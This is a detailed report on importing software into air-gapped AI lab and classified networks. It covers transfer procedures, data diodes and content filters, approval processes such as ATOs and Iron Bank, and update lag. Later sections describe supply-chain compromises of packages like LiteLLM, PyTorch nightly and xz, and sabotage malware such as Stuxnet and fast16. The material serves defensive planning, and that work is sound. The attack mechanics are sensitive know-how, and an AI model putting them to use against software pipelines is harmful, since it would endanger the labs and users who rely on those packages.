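However, a lab that skips releases has more commits to search when something breaks. Luu points out that a fault is easier to trace among 500 commits than among a few thousand, and a lab that jumped from PyTorch 2.13 to 2.15 would have about 6,100 to search. A fixed schedule also does little for a researcher who reads a new paper on Monday and wants to try its code on Tuesday, because that code may need three packages nobody at the lab has used before.

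## Moving software across the gap

A researcher with internet access can install three unfamiliar packages in a minute or two. On an air-gapped network, the same packages go through about eight steps, and the delay depends mostly on how many of those steps have to wait for a person.

### From request to installation

Splunk, which makes data-analysis software, publishes instructions for bringing a machine-learning container into an air-gapped site. The table below combines these instructions with government rules for classified networks. The rules cover only some of the approvals, so part of the last column shows how a lab would probably divide the work.

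| Step | What happens | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A researcher names a package and version, and a resolver lists its dependencies | A manager, for each package or once for each person |
| Download | Staff fetch the files on the unclassified side | The import team |
| Hash and signature check | Staff compare the files with what the publisher released | The import team |
| First scan | Scanners search for malware and known security holes | A security officer, if a scanner flags something |
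| Transfer | Designated staff carry the files, or a one-way link or filter passes them | The official responsible for the classified network, who authorises the route |
| Second scan | Staff on the classified side repeat the scan | A security officer on that side |
| Publication | Staff load the files into an internal repository | The repository's administrator |
| Installation | The researcher installs from the repository | The researcher, once the lab has permission to run the software |

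Staff have to download packages on a machine with the same operating system, Python version and processor type as the isolated machines, because Python's installer, pip, picks files built for the machine it runs on. An engineer who used a Mac laptop would carry across packages that the cluster couldn't install.

A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character changes the number. If the hash matches the one in the lock file, nobody has altered the file since the lab locked that version. A signature also shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key approved the file. Neither shows that the code is harmless, since a publisher can sign something malicious. The signatures have to cross the gap too, or the machines on the classified side would have none to check. HPE's *Package Repository Management with Nexus* requires administrators of Cray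 supercomputers to copy the signatures along with the container images.

The second scan can catch a file that somebody added or changed on the way, but its reliability depends on the scanner's data. Splunk suggests Trivy, an open-source scanner for known security holes, which works offline if the lab keeps a local copy of the vulnerability database. That database changes daily, so the lab also has to import updates to it.

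Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), files that fail a check stay in quarantine until someone reviews them. *Content Filtering* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, adds that the reviewer must not be the person who sent the file, so researchers can't release their own imports. The Australian rules also call for a log of every transfer, ideally including who authorised it and why. For secret and top secret systems, staff verify the whole log at least monthly. This check doesn't delay imports, but it may find abuse weeks after it happens.

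SAS, which makes analytics software, compares publishing software through a full repository product, such as Nexus or Artifactory, with publishing it as a folder of files on a plain web server. The repository product controls who can use what and keeps audit records, while the web server is simpler to run.

### Discs, one-way links and filters

Carrying discs or tapes by hand is the only route that keeps a network air-gapped in Shirey's strict sense. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), the official who authorises a network must approve the use of removable media, and any stand-in must hold the rank of colonel or equivalent. Only designated staff may make the transfers. A lab worried about insiders can also require two people for each transfer, so that nobody can add an extra file alone. If the discs can be written only once, nobody can use the same disc to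 bring data back.

How much data staff can carry depends on the medium. A CD holds about 0.7 gigabytes, so a ten-gigabyte container, a normal size for AI software, would need fifteen of them. High-capacity drives can move even the largest files. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked briefcases for installation on Venado, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

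A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, usually because it has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other. Nothing can leak back along it, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. Confirmations can't come back, so the sender needs another way to check whether a file arrived.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, uses both a one-way link and tapes carried by an operator. According to Livermore Computing, the laboratory's computing centre, files typically cross the link in 10 to 15 minutes, and the system can hold one terabyte. The tape route generally delivers files within four hours and has room for three terabytes. A strict air gap would therefore delay each transfer by a few hours, which matters little for software released every two months.

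A diode doesn't inspect what passes through it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns against relying on one without other protection, because malware that gets in can try to send secrets out through any return route. A cross-domain solution adds inspection, and may combine diodes with content filters, virus scanners and sealed environments where suspicious files run under observation. It should block all data except what fits rules set in advance.

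The US National Security Agency sets requirements for designing, testing and running these devices through a programme called Raise the Bar, and it updates the requirements every year, according to Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing. A device normally has to be on an approved baseline list before an agency may connect it to the Pentagon's classified networks. The Air Force's X-ARBITOR device went through months of laboratory testing to get onto the list, according to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*. An agency that wants to use an unlisted device needs a letter of exception and a plan for replacing the device.

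Adam recommends buying a listed device where possible. Modifying one requires more laboratory tests, and building a new one takes at least two to five years and millions of dollars. Pentagon policy does, however, allow interim approval of an urgent, mission-critical connection within 24 to 48 hours.

According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, Raise the Bar covers devices that protect US government secrets and devices sold for export. A private lab that holds no government secrets could therefore design its own import route without waiting for a place on the list. But it would have trouble learning from the official standards, because the NSA keeps them on government networks.

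### Why filters handle software badly

Content filters work best on simple, predictable data. They can check every field of a fixed-format message, or convert a Word document to PDF to destroy any malicious code hidden in it. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) permits defence contractors to move less secret material off a classified system only as plain text, web pages or one of three image formats.

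Compiled software doesn't fit this approach, because converting a program to another format would destroy it and filters are built to remove the instructions it contains. New Zealand requires agencies to block all executable files from entering confidential, secret and top secret domains, though GCSB recommends a procedure for exceptions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), the gateway instead runs each executable automatically in a sandbox and checks for suspicious behaviour. That can catch crude malware, but a library of AI kernels does almost nothing until a program calls it on the right chip, and a careful attacker can write code that stays inactive until after the test.

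Containers are also hard to filter because of their size. Each one is an archive of other archives, often holding tens of thousands of files, and the filter has to unpack them all. Filters limit the processor time, memory and disk space used for unpacking, because an attacker can build a small archive that expands until the machine fails. A legitimate AI container may exceed limits that staff set with office documents in mind. According to GCSB, the filter then stops inspecting the file, blocks it and alerts an administrator. Staff can raise the limits, but inspections then take longer.

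Model weights are even harder to check, because a filter can confirm that the file has the right format but cannot detect whether somebody has tampered with the terabytes of numbers in it.

Software nevertheless passes through these devices. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, announced that a Pentagon software-development service could use one from Amazon Web Services to move software from its unclassified side to its secret side. Staff had often burned CDs by hand for this. Mohseni gives no transfer times, but the device surely saves much labour. For compiled software, a filter is most useful for checking hashes and signatures, and people have to examine the code itself before the transfer.

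### Livermore's daily copy

Livermore has removed most of the waiting for one large class of software. Its computing centre used to maintain the Python Wheelhouse, a collection of packages that staff copied to the classified network so that users didn't have to. It has since replaced the Wheelhouse with a shared installation of the repository manager Nexus. When a user on an unclassified machine types the usual pip command, Nexus supplies its own copy of the package or, if it doesn't have one, fetches the package from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and keeps a copy. About every weekday morning, Livermore copies the entire contents of Nexus to the classified network. The service also handles Docker containers and packages for JavaScript and Java.

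A package requested on Monday afternoon should therefore arrive on Tuesday morning, and one requested on Friday afternoon should arrive on Monday. The researcher who reads a paper on Monday could try its code on Tuesday after all, if the three packages it needs are on PyPI. Pip fetches their dependencies too, so those also cross. Nobody fills in a form for each package. Livermore's file transfer service works similarly. On the application form, Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), users give their clearance level, a contact in their programme and a relevant approved plan. A computer coordinator then approves the account, and approval for transfers into the classified network doesn't expire.

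Livermore's example is good evidence that isolation alone need not delay an ordinary package by more than about a day, or a long weekend at worst. Its network protects nuclear weapons work, so the lab is very unlikely to have relaxed the isolation for convenience. If an organisation takes weeks to import a package, the cause is probably approval, review or a shortage of people to copy it.

However, Livermore's description of the Nexus service mentions no human review of a package between PyPI and the classified network. The centre makes users responsible for guarding against viruses in files they transfer individually, and it may also run automatic scans that it doesn't describe publicly. Even so, a malicious package that one user installed by mistake could reach the classified side the next morning. Livermore Computing has no electronic link out of the classified network, so the malware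 could not easily send anything out, but it could still damage files or corrupt results. A lab defending itself against the most capable states would have to add its own checks between the cache and the morning copy, and the lag would depend on how long those checks took.

The cache also contains only the packages and versions that somebody has requested. A researcher on the classified side who finds a package missing has to install it on an unclassified machine and wait for the next copy of the cache. If a project fixes a security hole and nobody on the unclassified side installs the fixed version, the classified side keeps the old one.

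The system doesn't cover drivers or firmware, so administrators have to import and install them separately. Code that a researcher installs directly from GitHub doesn't pass through PyPI, so Nexus doesn't store it. Livermore Computing saves PyTorch users some of the work by offering ready-made environments. It also has a PyTorch guide for AMD machines, including El Capitan, its largest supercomputer.

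Users can send other files through the transfer service, but it can't process a directory, and it changes every hyphen in a file name to an underscore. Pip would reject a Python package renamed this way because it uses the hyphens to separate the version from the type of machine the package was built for. Users can avoid both problems by packing everything into a single archive before sending it and unpacking it on the other side.

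### What breaks after arrival

A package that worked on the unclassified side may fail on the classified side, usually because it relied on something that a connected machine supplies without the user noticing. Missing indirect dependencies are the most familiar case. Splunk's troubleshooting guide lists the error "No module named X", which means the container lacks a Python library. Someone then has to rebuild the container with that library and transfer the whole container again.

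Missing libraries tend to show up one at a time, because a program stops at the first one it can't find. An engineer who imports that library may then discover that another is missing. If the site copies files across once a day, three missing libraries could take three days to import. Engineers can find most of them before the transfer by rehearsing with the network cable unplugged.

Some software contains the address of a public server and ignores the internal repository. The German research centre DFKI set up a package cache for its Pegasus cluster. *PyPI Cache Now Live* (Folz, 2023) warns users that pip bypasses this cache if a container specifies its own package address. This only slows the download on a connected cluster, but on an isolated one the installation fails until somebody finds the address and changes it. Splunk's scripts try to fetch updates from GitHub, and the company advises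 offline users to disable or remove those steps.

Even with the right address, a program may reject the internal repository's certificate, which proves the server's identity. An isolated lab would normally issue its own certificates, but C3 AI's *Example Configuration to Use Sonatype Nexus as a Repository Server* says the company's AI platform doesn't support private certificates for this purpose. The lab would have to use an unencrypted connection or obtain a certificate from a public authority. Public certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, so staff would have to carry in a new one about twice a year.

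Licence checks cause similar trouble. Many commercial compilers and debuggers check for a valid licence when they start, and some do this by contacting the maker's server. An isolated lab needs a version that accepts a licence file or a licence server inside the network, and it should settle this before signing the contract. These licences usually expire, so if nobody renews one, the tool can stop working even though nothing else has changed.

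Telemetry, the usage and performance data that a program sends to its maker, is easier to do without. Splunk's container can't send its performance traces to the company's cloud from an isolated site, so the customer either gives up that service or sets up a gateway inside the network. A failed connection goes unnoticed if the program stops trying immediately, but if it waits thirty seconds for an answer each time it starts, a job on thousands of chips wastes thirty seconds on all of them. Labs should also switch telemetry off because malware tries to contact outside addresses too, so security staff have to investigate every harmless attempt.

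## Getting approval to run software, and how long it takes

Staff can transfer a package to an air-gapped network and install it without having permission to run it. On US military networks, an official must first accept the risk of running it, and this step has a worse reputation for delays than the transfer.

### Authority to operate

An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's signed decision to accept the risk of running a system on a government network. The Defense Department follows the Risk Management Framework (RMF) to reach that decision. Security staff rate how much harm a breach would do and choose appropriate controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. Engineers put the controls in place and assessors test them. The official then reviews the results and a plan for fixing any failures, and signs or refuses. An approval usually lasts up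 to three years.

An ATO covers all of a system's machines, settings and software, and the assessors' evidence describes the versions they tested. Engineers can install routine patches without a new assessment, but a security officer has to decide whether a larger change alters the risk enough to need one. For an office system, the officer might make that decision a few times a year. For vLLM, at one release a fortnight, the officer would make it about 78 times during a three-year approval. Some releases, such as 0.20.0, change PyTorch, CUDA and Python together. A cautious officer could reasonably want a new assessment for a release like that, but the next release would be out before the assessors had started.

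Pentagon officials have made the same complaint. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, argued in 2025 that an ATO is a "static environment" that doesn't help troops (Dixon 2025, *Pentagon to launch SWIFT program May 1*). The law firm PilieroMazza cites a January 2025 report in which the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, blamed manual reviews and extensive documentation for slowing critical software. According to Sonatype's *Decoding SWFT*, the resulting delays often exceed 18 months, enough time for 39 vLLM releases. However, Sonatype sells tools for speeding up this work, and its figure is for approving a whole system, which takes much longer than approving an update to a running system.

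### Approving the process instead of the version

With a continuous ATO, the official approves the process that produces updates, and the approval covers each new version from that process. The DoD's chief information officer describes this as a move away from a "point-in-time risk assessment". A 2022 Pentagon memo requires the team to monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software in an approved way. The official doesn't have to study every release of vLLM, but can withdraw the approval if the team stops meeting these requirements.

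Platform One, an Air Force software programme, was an early user of this method. Its guide, *Grogu's guide to devsecops*, lists its products, including Party Bus and Iron Bank. Party Bus is a hosting service where military teams build and run programs under Platform One's own approval. Iron Bank is a store of hardened containers, which are packaged programs that have been stripped down, scanned and configured to a security standard. Programmes across the department can download a container and reuse the evidence that comes with it.

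A programme that uses a container accepted by Iron Bank still needs an ATO for the system on which the container runs, and its authorising official may or may not accept Iron Bank's evidence. Anchore says the Iron Bank route takes two weeks, compared with 18 months for the traditional one, but it has an interest in the comparison because it makes one of the scanners that Iron Bank uses.

### A PyTorch container in Iron Bank

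Iron Bank's *Getting Started* describes the process for a new container. The contributor fills in a form, and Iron Bank's staff prioritize the request and create a repository for it. The contributor then writes a build recipe that starts from a base image Iron Bank has already hardened. For the ordinary PyTorch container, the base image is a version of Red Hat's Linux. The contributor also writes a manifest listing the files to download from the internet, with a hash for each.

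According to Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline*, an automated pipeline downloads the listed files, checks their hashes and builds the container without internet access. The build can use copies of a few package indexes, including PyPI, but fails if it tries to reach anything else on the internet. This catches many of the hidden downloads that would break a program on an isolated network, but not those that happen only when the finished program runs, such as tiktoken fetching its vocabulary file.

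The scanners Anchore and Twistlock then compare the container's packages with lists of known security holes, ClamAV looks for viruses, and OpenSCAP checks the settings against the Pentagon's rules for Red Hat Linux. The contributor fixes each problem the scanners find or explains in writing why a fix isn't needed, for example because the program never calls the faulty function. Iron Bank's staff review these explanations and merge the container into the main collection, and the pipeline signs and publishes it.

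Scanning continues after publication, because people keep discovering holes in software that hasn't changed. Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets the deadlines for dealing with them:

| Severity of the finding | Justify within | Fix or mitigate within |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days |
| High | 10 days | 35 days |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days |

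Iron Bank used to hold back an update until staff had approved the justifications. Its *ABC/ORAs* announced that updates would instead become available as soon as the pipeline succeeded, and the justifications would follow. A container that misses the deadlines gets the label "Non-Compliant" but stays in the store, so its users have to decide whether to keep running it.

Under these rules, a new version of PyTorch could reach users within a day or so of its submission. Yet in about November 2025, Iron Bank's PyTorch container still held version 2.6.0, which PyTorch had released on 29 January, according to Weekly Project News. By then PyTorch was at 2.9, three releases later. Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, an automatically generated task list, marked the container as end-of-life and listed 33 new findings.

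None of the 33 findings was in PyTorch's own code, and all were of low or medium severity. The highest estimated likelihood that anyone would exploit one was 0.02 percent. Thirty of the findings were ten flaws in binutils, a set of tools for assembling compiled programs, each counted three times because both scanners reported it and one of them counted two packages separately. Of the other three, one was in Python and two were in the installer pip. Iron Bank listed 12 new findings for a separate version of the container built for NVIDIA chips, also of low or medium severity and outside PyTorch's code. These counts leave out older findings that contributors had already justified.

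A newer PyTorch would also have had known security flaws. In September 2026 Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, listed ten open security issues in its PyTorch package. Several are in functions that load saved models, and these affect all of its current releases. Debian was packaging version 2.12.1 when the PyTorch project had already released 2.14.0. Debian's volunteers have internet access and need no ATO, so some of the lag comes from the work of packaging.

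The same seems to be true of Iron Bank. Its container included Python 3.12.12, which came out in October 2025, so the pipeline had rebuilt it within the previous few weeks, but its PyTorch was nine months old. Updates no longer wait for review, so review can't explain the old version. Most likely nobody had submitted a newer PyTorch that built successfully, and Iron Bank's scoring gives contributors little reason to submit one. In the *Overall Risk Assessment*, open vulnerabilities count for 90 of the 100 points and use of an automatic update tool for 5, so a contributor can score well by patching the parts that scanners flag without updating the framework.

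Other AI containers in the store had aged in much the same way:

- The container for NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program for running models that has nothing to do with OpenAI's Triton compiler, dated from December 2024. Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/triton-inference-server/server* reported 170 new findings, including flaws that became public in August 2025. They come down to about 40 separate problems, one of them from 2017.
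- A container that gives researchers notebooks on GPU machines had 443 new findings. Iron Bank's *chore(findings): aiml/jupyter/jupyter_gpu_codeserver_proxy* marks four of the layers it rests on as end-of-life, including its Linux and its Python. Contributors have to update such layers from the bottom up, and a different team may look after each one.

Hardening can also break software. Iron Bank's *Cannot use S3 bucket as model repository* describes a hardened Triton server that wouldn't start when its models were in Amazon's S3 storage, though NVIDIA's own container worked. The user who reported the problem suspected a missing library. Another user compared the two versions and concluded that some CUDA libraries were missing from the one in Iron Bank. A connected user can temporarily switch to NVIDIA's container, but on an isolated network someone has to import and approve it first.

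The PyTorch comparison is a year old, and contributors may have caught up since. But it shows that quick approval isn't enough to keep software current, because someone also has to be responsible for each container and submit every new version. Chainguard, which sells hardened containers, rebuilds them every night and leaves out whatever the program doesn't need. An AI lab could do the same for the few dozen containers it depends on most.

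### The fast-track reforms

In April 2025 Arrington signed a memo creating the Software Fast Track (SWFT). According to Carahsoft's *Accelerating Secure Software*, it would use AI to replace the ATO and the RMF when the department bought new software. Under Arrington's plan, a vendor would submit a list of its product's components and an independent assessment. Software would review them, and a product that passed would get provisional approval without waiting for human review. Arrington said, "I'm blowing up the RMF," and hoped that by the following year ATOs would be "something I never hear about" (DevX's *DoD launches SWFT program to modernize software acquisition*).

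MeriTalk reported that the department received more than 500 responses to its request for ideas from companies and planned to draft a framework by the end of July 2025. In September 2025, it announced a replacement for the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which spreads security work over five phases from design to operation. The new construct keeps ATOs but emphasizes continuous ones. GovCIO's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes SWFT as moving from its original 90-day sprint to a permanent system that also relies on continuous ATOs. As of late 2026, the reforms have changed how officials are supposed to grant approvals, but software still needs approval. The Pentagon has not published figures showing how much time the reforms save.

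Even if SWFT works as planned, it suits an AI lab's software badly, because it depends on a vendor that wants a sale and will prepare the evidence. vLLM and most of the packages around it have no vendor, and their maintainers have no reason to fill in Pentagon forms. A company such as Red Hat can do the paperwork for the projects it sells support for, but the lab's own staff would have to do it for the rest.

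### How far behind the networks run

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy requires vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Konrad Defense. This is a target, and the Pentagon has not reported how often vendors meet it.

The best-documented case is GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Defense Department had promised xAI's Grok for "early 2026" and then announced that it would add ChatGPT, without giving a date. OpenAI announced the addition on 9 February, Business Sandesh reported. Both models became available on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement, according to DefenseScoop and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Those 203 days were the time taken to add a new supplier and may have included contract negotiations. The version of ChatGPT that arrived in August could have been recent.

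The official who complained to Vincent in September 2026 about slow work on government systems was also describing GenAI.mil, and objected to missing features rather than old models, so the complaint can't be used to estimate lag behind an air gap. The official was comparing a personal Claude subscription with a platform that had no API, the interface through which other programs can call a model. Other users may have been able to build agents, even though the official could not. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) repeats the Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands of agents deployed by May, and in July GenAI.mil staff were training sailors to build them.

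There are few dates to compare for classified networks. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and delivered its weights by hand to Los Alamos in May, at most 45 days later. That delivery was to a single laboratory and had strong backing from both sides. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud in May 2024, about 14 months after its public release, and the service still needed accreditation. Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that military users of Palantir's Maven system had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Anthropic's models, but he didn't give the versions or their dates.

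| Item | Reported time | Kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore's package mirror | About one day | Classified |
| o3 to Los Alamos, from public release to delivery | At most 45 days | Classified |
| GPT-4 on Microsoft's isolated cloud, from public release | About 14 months | Top secret |
| New models under Hegseth's strategy | 30 days (target) | Not specified |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, from announcement | 203 days | Unclassified |
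| PyTorch in Iron Bank, late 2025 | At least nine months | Unclassified store that classified programmes draw on |
| Traditional ATO for a new system | Often over 18 months (Sonatype) | Mixed |
| Approval through Iron Bank | Two weeks (Anchore) | Mixed |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. But a package reaches one classified network in a day, while a store that any connected contributor can update was nine months behind, and isolation explains very little of that difference.

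### Calculating the lag

A lab can estimate its own lag from D, the number of days a version takes to get through collection, transfer and approval, and T, the number of days between updates. The software is D days old when it is installed and D + T days old when the next update replaces it, so its average age is D + T/2. This assumes that each update starts from the newest version available when the process begins.

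| Arrangement | D | T | Average age in days | Complete vLLM releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily mirror | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Two-week approval, fortnightly updates | 14 | 14 | 21 | 1 |
| Two-week approval, quarterly updates | 14 | 90 | 59 | 4 |
| 60-day approval, fortnightly updates | 60 | 14 | 67 | 4 |
| 60-day approval, quarterly updates | 60 | 90 | 105 | 7 |

A lab with slow approval and quarterly updates can cut the average age of its software by roughly 40 percent by either speeding up approval or updating more often, but it has to do both to bring the average down to a month or less. Frequent updates also take more staff when approval is slow. With 60-day approvals and fortnightly updates, reviewers would have four or five versions of the same program in progress at once. If they can handle only one at a time, the interval between updates can't be shorter than the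 approval time, so a 60-day approval means an average age of at least 90 days.

A delay of 105 days spans fewer than two PyTorch releases, which a training lab could probably tolerate. Waiting is far worse when a researcher needs a package that nobody at the lab has used, because there is no older version to work with in the meantime. The researcher waits the full D days, which is one day with a mirror like Livermore's and two months with a 60-day approval. Rather than wait two months, most people would drop the research idea or write a worse version of the package themselves.

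A private lab can choose D itself, because it doesn't need a government official's signature unless it holds government secrets. It could give its import process a standing approval and individually review only the programs that run next to the weights. But the SL5 Task Force plans to base its full standard on the Pentagon's rules for secret data, and a lab that adopted those rules unchanged could face the same approval delays.

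### Whether faster approval lowers security

Critics of faster approval reasonably worry that a continuous process that publishes updates within hours will let a malicious update through just as quickly. Iron Bank now publishes before anyone has reviewed the findings, and its scanners mainly detect problems that someone has already reported. A delay gives users elsewhere time to discover malicious releases as well as ordinary bugs.

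Slow approval also delays security fixes. In December 2025 GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, listed a flaw in vLLM that let a harmless-looking model repository run an attacker's code, even when the user had told vLLM not to trust code from the repository. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw, but a site that put this version through a 60-day approval would have run the vulnerable one for two more months. An air gap would have hindered this attack, because vLLM had to fetch the malicious code from a second repository. It would do less against a flaw that vuln.today listed in October 2026, because anyone with an account inside the network could have exploited it. In some configurations, that flaw let one user crash a vLLM engine that others were sharing.

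The reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform for pay, personnel, logistics and maintenance, can't yet be blamed on fast software approval. According to Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, contractors reportedly discovered the breach earlier in the year while patching a vulnerability. One source said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which manages the rest of the cloud. The Pentagon has not officially confirmed the attack. Nothing in the report connects the flaw to a hasty approval. Blaming a slow patch would also be premature, because the contractors may have been patching a different flaw from the one the intruders used. Cloud One also isn't an air-gapped system.

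A lab can rush fixes for serious security flaws and let ordinary new versions wait two weeks, which by the formula adds 14 days to their age. Cutting approval from 18 months to two weeks also gives up less protection than it seems to, because assessors in the traditional process spend most of their time on settings and documents. They seldom read the source code of a library as large as PyTorch, so they would very probably miss a skilled attacker's backdoor that the scanners had also missed.

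## Checking imported software for tampering

An attacker who can't connect to an isolated network can tamper with software that the lab's staff will carry in. *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article by Sonatype, which sells checking tools, calls isolation half of a control because it governs how software gets in but not what the software contains. A package altered at its source can pass the usual import checks.

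### How a trusted package turns malicious

Several recent attacks began with stolen credentials. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The attackers had started five days earlier with Trivy, the scanner that Splunk suggests for checking containers at air-gapped sites. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, they redirected Trivy's version labels on GitHub to a malicious release, which exposed the token LiteLLM used for publishing on PyPI.

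The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. One user found the malware because his computer ran out of memory. The malicious code started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another. More carefully written malware might have stayed hidden for much longer.

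Attackers can also take over the system that builds a package. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how this happened to LiteLLM in October. In May, the company had accidentally published a file containing a master key. It removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to gain control of all LiteLLM's code repositories, and later pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. Each release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malicious version on 21 October.

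The malicious LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, had a similar problem in December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how an attacker poisoned a cache of files that the project reused between builds. The attacker later used an old, unrevoked token to publish more malicious versions. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) counts four malicious releases, which were available for over 12 hours in total.

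Attackers can distribute malware without a break-in by giving a package a name that resembles a legitimate one. In January 2025 somebody uploaded packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI, hoping developers would mistake them for software from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PyPI removed the credential-stealing packages within about an hour. Sonatype points out that developers used to check package names unintentionally when they typed them. An AI coding assistant that picks its own dependencies removes that check.

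In December 2022, an attacker targeted PyTorch's nightly builds, the unfinished versions it publishes every day. These builds needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server. The attacker put a different package with the same name on PyPI, and pip preferred that one. The malicious package copied SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. PyTorch learned of the attack on 30 December, five days after the first affected installations. The stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed its package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. An isolated lab with its own internal packages could be attacked the same way if its mirror fetched an outsider's package with the same name as one of them.

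Tampering is hardest to notice when the attacker is a patient insider. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to xz, a compression tool in nearly every Linux system, and became one of its maintainers. On 24 February 2024 they released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it on 29 March after investigating why remote logins took half a second longer than usual.

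| Case | Time to detection or removal | What the malicious code did | What an air gap would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | 5 days | Copied keys and files | Theft |
| xz, February 2024 | 34 days | Opened machines to the holder of a secret key | Entry from outside, but not from inside the network |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Over 12 hours | Mined cryptocurrency | The mining, which needs a server to hand out work |
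| DeepSeek look-alikes, January 2025 | About 1 hour | Copied credentials | Theft |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Copied credentials and, by mistake, froze machines | Theft, but not the freezing |
| Telnyx, a telephone company's package, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Copied credentials | Theft |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Copied credentials and loaded remote-control tools | Theft and remote control |

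The attacks have continued steadily. LiteLLM reports that a campaign in May 2026 affected Mistral's Python package and more than 170 JavaScript packages. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package on PyPI (Fadilpašić, 2026). Aikido found that the malicious code looked for Microsoft cloud and GitHub credentials every time Python started (*Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*).

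A strict air gap would therefore have stopped all of these thefts, but a restricted network might not have. The fake torchtriton sent its data out as DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and a network that blocks web traffic may still let those through. The machines that download packages on the unclassified side are also exposed. If one of them holds the key the lab uses to sign approved imports, an attacker who steals it could sign a malicious package as the lab's own.

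None of these attackers set out to damage anyone's work, but the air gap would not have stopped them from doing so, because their code would still have run on the isolated network.

### Malware on isolated networks

In 2008, somebody plugged an infected USB drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, disclosed in 2010 that the malware, later called Agent.btz, had spread to both unclassified and classified networks. The clean-up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned USB drives for a time. Agent.btz copied itself and details of the infected machine to any drive plugged into it, so ordinary use of the drives could have carried information back out.

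The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached the isolated network of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, most probably on a USB drive. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Some of its components had valid signatures because the attackers had stolen signing keys from two hardware companies.

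Both cases show that malware can cross an air gap on media that staff carry in. They are weaker evidence about the risk from open-source packages, because neither attacker needed to compromise an upstream project. But a lab that imports hundreds of packages a week gives attackers far more chances than a plant that occasionally updates its controllers.

### Why sabotage needs no outgoing connection

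A thief has to get data out. A saboteur can put all the instructions in the malicious code and never communicate with it again.

The closest known precedent for an attack on research is fast16, malware from 2005 that researchers publicly identified only in 2026. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a program that looked for certain engineering and physics software and altered it in memory as the computer loaded it. Its 101 rules for finding and changing code included a block of arithmetic that scaled numbers in the target's calculations, producing small but systematic errors. The rules best matched three simulation packages, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use to model crashes and explosions.

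Recalculating on another computer would have exposed the errors, so fast16 also copied itself across the network to make other computers produce the same ones. Nearly ten years after somebody uploaded its main program to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many virus scanners, only one of those scanners flags it.

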